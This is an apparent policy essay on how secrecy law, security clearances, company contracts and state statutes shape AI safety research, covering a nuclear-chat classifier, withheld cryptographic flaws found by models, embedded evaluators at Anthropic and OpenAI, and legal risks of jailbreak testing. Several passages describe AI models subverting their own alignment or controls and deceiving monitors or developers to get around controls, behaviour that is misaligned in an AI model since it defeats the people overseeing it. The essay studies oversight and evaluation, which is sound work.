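The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers inventions that the government neither owns nor controls, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office screens applications and sends the sensitive ones to a defence agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The maximum penalty for wilful disclosure is a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*.

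At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Patent Office imposed 356 of them that year, up from 125 the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent practice, puts the total for fiscal 2025 at 6,543, including 18 new orders on private inventors. Most of the others cover work by government employees or contractors.

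Inventors have little warning of a review, because the list of subjects that prompt one is secret. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, found that the last readable version dates from 1971. It includes chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. An inventor can petition against an order and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary, without necessarily knowing why the agency objected. The Act also provides for compensation, but the inventor has to prove a loss on an invention that no customer or investor was allowed to see. Nestor thinks the orders may be unconstitutional restraints on speech, and the Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls the ones on private inventors "constitutionally suspect", but few orders have reached a court.

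An AI developer can avoid the Act by not seeking a patent, and developers generally protect weights and training methods as trade secrets anyway. A safety researcher is also unlikely to patent a jailbreak. The Act might apply to a new training or encryption method, but it mostly gives companies another reason to keep such methods secret.

### What a clearance gives and takes away

A person can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency, or a company with classified work, sponsors them for a job that requires one. Investigators then look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. In 2024 a Top Secret clearance typically took about eight months, and a Secret one between four and five, although some people got interim access sooner. A cleared person may still see only the classified information their job requires.

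Only American citizens can hold a full clearance. A non-citizen with rare expertise can sometimes get a "limited access authorization", which covers information only up to Secret and excludes Restricted Data. Allied governments can also arrange access for their own cleared staff, which might help Britain's AI Security Institute. That arrangement would not help a Brazilian researcher at Berkeley, and a large share of AI researchers at American universities are foreign.

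Everyone with a clearance signs a lifelong promise not to disclose classified information. People who see the most sensitive intelligence must also submit any writing that might touch on it for government review before showing it to an editor or an uncleared co-author. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement in 1980 against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without permission. The court awarded his profits to the government, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

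For example, an academic might suspect that the NSA's threshold for dangerous hacking ability is too high. Without a clearance, she can publish her suspicion and the public evidence for it, but she can't check it. If she had a clearance, she might read the benchmark and discover that she was right. She could then tell the NSA, which might fix the threshold, but she couldn't tell her readers. Even her original argument might now need review, because repeating it would hint at what she had seen. If the NSA ignored her, she could go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but she couldn't publish what she had found in a journal.

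Morland and his editors faced this choice in 1979 and refused clearances, because accepting them would have restricted what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and read the secret evidence, but could not discuss it with their clients.

### A nuclear filter that the government graded

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, shows what cleared experts can contribute. In August 2025 the company announced a classifier that separates harmless conversations about nuclear science from ones that might help someone build a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic and the NNSA had by then been working together for over a year, originally on ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

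The NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation was dangerous. Anthropic and its partners then tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* says they used artificial prompts to protect the privacy of real users. NNSA experts checked whether the classifier's results were correct, so people with secret knowledge could assess the tool without explaining the physics behind each judgment.

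Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing, which would mean about a dozen mistakes in 300 prompts. It deployed the classifier on real conversations and promised to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The accuracy figure is encouraging, but it comes from a small test with invented prompts, and real users ask stranger questions. A determined spy would phrase requests to look innocent.

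The company had a sound reason for involving the government. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes these risks hard to evaluate for "a private company acting alone". The same is true of an outside evaluator acting alone. Anyone can send Claude nuclear questions and see which ones it blocks, but only someone with the right clearance can say whether an answer that got through was dangerous. The public has to trust the judgement of the NNSA, which was checking a tool it had helped to build.

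### Flaws that two companies chose not to publish

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models at each company had independently turned up weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind the methods and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of discovery.

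Officials had already given a partial account on December 2, when the NSA and two other federal bodies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be consistent if the danger is serious but some way off, but an outsider cannot tell.

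The companies described the secrecy as their own decision, and the laws above would have given officials little power to impose it. The discoveries came from private research, so the government could classify its own analysis of them but not the companies' work. The discoveries have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and a mathematical attack on a cipher is an unlikely subject for a patent. Export rules might restrict sending the methods privately to a colleague abroad, but they generally exempt technology its author publishes openly. The government could still have asked a court for an injunction, as it did in 1979, though this time it would have had no specific statute to rely on. Commerce had shut down Anthropic's newest models six months earlier, which may have influenced the companies' decision, but there is no evidence that anyone threatened either company over the cryptography.

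Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic therefore seems to decide how much to publish by how dangerous the result is. This is reasonable, but it means that the public can check only the least important findings.

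Publication also made those results easier to verify. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can confirm a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. The HAWK code recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. A subtler improvement, like the one against AES, may need a formal proof and experts to check that the proof states the right theorem.

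This suggests a compromise for some secret attacks. An independent cryptographer could generate a key and challenge the company to break it. Success would prove that the attack works without revealing how, although everyone would then know which algorithm had failed. The method would be less useful if the December weaknesses only make attacks somewhat easier. The companies have not said whether that is the case.

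### The review of the 1980s

American cryptographers have cooperated with the NSA in this way before. In 1978 the agency had a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act placed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but had it lifted within two months after his university protested. The episode showed that the Act was a clumsy way to control academic research. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group to find an alternative, and in 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system.

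Authors could send the NSA a paper before publishing it. If the agency objected, they could ask an advisory committee for its opinion, but they remained free to publish regardless of what the agency or the committee said. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would damage research. The NSA objected to few papers, but in 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

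Both arrangements relied on persuasion, but the earlier one had public rules and a committee outside the agency. The December statement gives no criteria for withholding a result and does not mention the companies consulting anyone outside the government. A professor in 1982 also had more reason to resist an unreasonable request than an AI company does now, because the professor needed publications to build a career. The company loses little by keeping one mathematical result secret and gains the goodwill of officials who can restrict its products.

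The stakes are also higher, because the December findings concern security methods that people already use. Most of the papers in the 1980s described ways to protect information, so withholding one deprived people of better protection.

### A testing programme in the Energy Department

Congress could bring much more AI research under secrecy law by having the government do the testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over information on request, possibly including model weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of federal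 oversight.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. It has not become law, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless its sponsors introduce it again.

The Energy Department could plausibly do this work. Its laboratories have powerful computers, secure buildings and cleared staff who understand weapons, and the NNSA already has experience with Claude. Unlike Executive Order 14409, the bill would give testers a legal right to what they need. But it also expressly provides for classified testing. Because the government would produce the results, Executive Order 13526 would allow officials to classify any whose release could damage national security. The bill mentions third-party assessments, where feasible, but does not guarantee that the assessors could publish. An independent researcher might therefore learn less about a model from its most thorough test than from a modest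 one by METR.

### How long to keep a secret

Warren's disparity of risk is still the best argument for secrecy. Officials can release a secret later if they were wrong to keep it, but nobody can withdraw a published method for making a weapon. The argument is especially strong for AI findings that a single person could use. Someone with a hydrogen bomb design still needs factories and a rare material, while someone with a method for a cryptographic attack may need only a computer. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further and argue that Washington should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national-security responsibility.

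But the argument can justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster is large enough, so a judge also needs to ask how likely the disaster is and how far secrecy would reduce the danger. Warren thought readers could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. He was probably right about the hydrogen bomb, but people often can't debate AI safety that way, because the public question is whether a safeguard works and the technical details are the evidence. A test designer can keep the dangerous questions secret and still publish the scoring method, the number of attempts and the overall result, which would let outsiders catch many mistakes.

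Secrecy also stays useful longer for a weapon design than for a software flaw. A bomb design can be worth keeping secret for decades, because the public has nothing to repair. A flaw in encryption is dangerous until people replace the encryption, and they will do that sooner if they know what is broken. Meanwhile, a rival laboratory may find the same flaw, as these two companies did independently. The companies plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027, but they have set no date for publishing what they found.

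## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The government cannot classify most of what an AI developer knows, so the developer usually decides which outsiders see it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access inside the company, though no statute required it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted such access. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

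### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let embedded evaluators check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he cited bank supervisors as a precedent. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The team has six people, with company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

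METR's best-known study of Anthropic mostly predates that access. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it checked Anthropic's records more than the models themselves.

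METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main statistical evidence was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

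It is even harder to say how much of this comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. However, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and it may still fail.

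Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason, since a list of what makes research faster would help every competitor go faster too. But a company would also want to keep such details secret for commercial reasons, and an outsider cannot separate the two motives. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

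METR's access did tell the public something new. Anthropic's August risk report said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version described a factor above 2 as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. In a blunter review that spring, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

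These disagreements count against Gyges's claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. But METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, so METR can embarrass the company but cannot make it do anything.

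### Apollo Research at OpenAI

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would spend four months inside OpenAI. The team would look for "subversion", in which a model tries to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls.

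Apollo was to test four claims: that training had not given models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests did not bring it out, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, monitoring systems and computing power for independent tests, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

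Access to people was more restricted. If an employee OpenAI hadn't approved in advance contacted the evaluators, the evaluators would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

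By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work further. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The announcement promised only "selected" models and "relevant" data, which is consistent with both accounts.

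A narrow scope would let Apollo discover a problem but not rule one out. Suppose OpenAI trains a model in five stages and lets Apollo study one of them. If Apollo finds that this stage rewarded the model for deceiving its monitors, it has disproved the first claim. If it finds nothing, the other four stages could still have rewarded deception, and Apollo would have learned little about OpenAI's other models. The remaining claims, about tests, internal use and detection, need evidence beyond one stage of training. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding at all. A reader who saw only that Apollo had found nothing might easily assume that it had ruled out a problem.

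The evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to help them. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the firings have left former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that used to be normal. The three had just lost their jobs, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. Even so, an employee who is unsure what is allowed has a good reason to tell an evaluator less.

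### What the contracts leave to the companies

| | METR's study at Anthropic | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | METR chose its methods; Anthropic could decline requests for information | The two agreed four claims but dispute how much access OpenAI owes |
| Who can end the work | Anthropic, by withdrawing access | It ends after four months unless OpenAI agrees to more |
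| Who may publish | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Who pays | METR took no payment but used free tokens (units of model use) from Anthropic | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |

Both evaluators can tell readers when redactions have weakened a report. Apollo also has a written assurance that OpenAI will not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal but not the information.

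Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a parallel six-week project more fully. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI pays for computing. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides each request for more access. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the hardest to reach through product law and the EU's AI Act.

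The companies also influence when findings appear. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, included time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is sensible for a jailbreak that criminals could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company's monitoring is poor, because publishing it would embarrass OpenAI but might not help an attacker.

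Refusing a fee keeps a company from paying for a conclusion, but an evaluator that publishes harsh findings can still lose the access its next study depends on. Resident bank examiners don't have this problem, because the bank cannot remove them. Evaluators also can't work for free indefinitely without other funders, so few organisations could afford METR's terms.

Contract access can still produce better evidence than an outsider could gather alone. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access and permissions that no American statute would have given it. METR could use their most capable internal models, read the models' raw chains of thought, and disclose the non-public information that the companies approved.

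### Researchers without a contract

A researcher with an ordinary account has to accept the developer's terms of service, which usually forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards without permission. Testing a safeguard involves trying to get around it, and a company that objects can close the account. In late 2023, Reid Southen, a film artist, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him, then banned two more accounts he opened to continue.

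The legal risk is smaller than researchers often fear, but hard to rule out. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a policeman had not broken the law by looking up a number plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer who sends a forbidden prompt from a valid account has probably not committed a crime. Opening a new account after a ban is riskier. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that a company had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. A study of political bias or flattery also may not count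 as security research.

Copyright law adds another uncertainty, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to create an exemption for research on AI bias and other harmful outputs. The Copyright Office had concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over accounts, not from that law. This conclusion somewhat reduced the concern about copyright, but platforms could still ban researchers' accounts.

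Earlier that year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed that developers voluntarily create a "safe harbour" with legal and technical parts. A developer would promise not to sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed rules on disclosing their findings, and not to suspend their accounts. Since a criminal could claim to be a researcher, universities or other independent bodies would vet applicants, or the company would offer a fair appeal. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and journalists signed an open letter in support.

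Developers have since adopted partial protections for outside researchers. Several have published rules that protect people who report security flaws, though some reserve the sole right to decide who acted in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, issued a standard promise to protect good-faith AI testing, which companies can adopt. Companies also pay for specific findings. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would make GPT-5 answer ten dangerous biology questions, but entrants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such a programme helps OpenAI repair its filters but does little for researchers who want to publish.

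Congress has not written the safe harbour into law. Outside the EU's Code of Practice, a researcher still mostly relies on each company's policy, which the company can change.

### What California and New York added

In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the first American state law written specifically for frontier developers. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds combine the two approaches that Ball and Ramakrishnan contrasted, one based on the model and the other on the company.

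These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the security of model weights and risks from internal use. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of information it removed and explains why. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

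The disclosure about evaluators is useful, but a company can comply by reporting that it used none. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law gives outsiders a right to test a model. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Auditors required by law would have been harder to turn away than METR or Apollo, even if the companies had still chosen and paid them.

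SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This could make embedded evaluators more important, because somebody has to compare what a company publishes with what it knows. METR did this with Anthropic's August report. Anthropic's wording was cautious rather than false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a similar comparison might someday uncover a false or misleading statement.

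Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public will see only anonymised annual summaries of incidents, starting in 2027. A loss of control counts as an incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts even without injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's definition could therefore cover some of the near misses that the European one leaves out, though the meaning of "materially" is open to dispute.

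The whistleblower rules in SB 53 protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer in another department who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general employment law. The rules don't protect embedded evaluators because they aren't the developer's employees. They also don't protect a safety employee who takes a concern to METR or Apollo, since outside evaluators are not among the permitted recipients. Legislators could easily close that gap, and the October firings show why it might matter.

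New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, with similar company thresholds and duties to publish a framework and reports on new models. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest the original bill came to a power to stop a model. The Act has no whistleblower rules, but New York's general law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a serious public danger to a supervisor or public body.

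Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add one to that year's defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress has not passed an override, but the 2026 Senate draft on unsafe models would override state laws.

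If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, METR and Apollo would keep whatever access their contracts give them, because neither law gave them that access. Researchers without contracts would lose more, because for many of them the published frameworks and risk summaries are the only account of a developer's safety work that the developer is legally required to provide.
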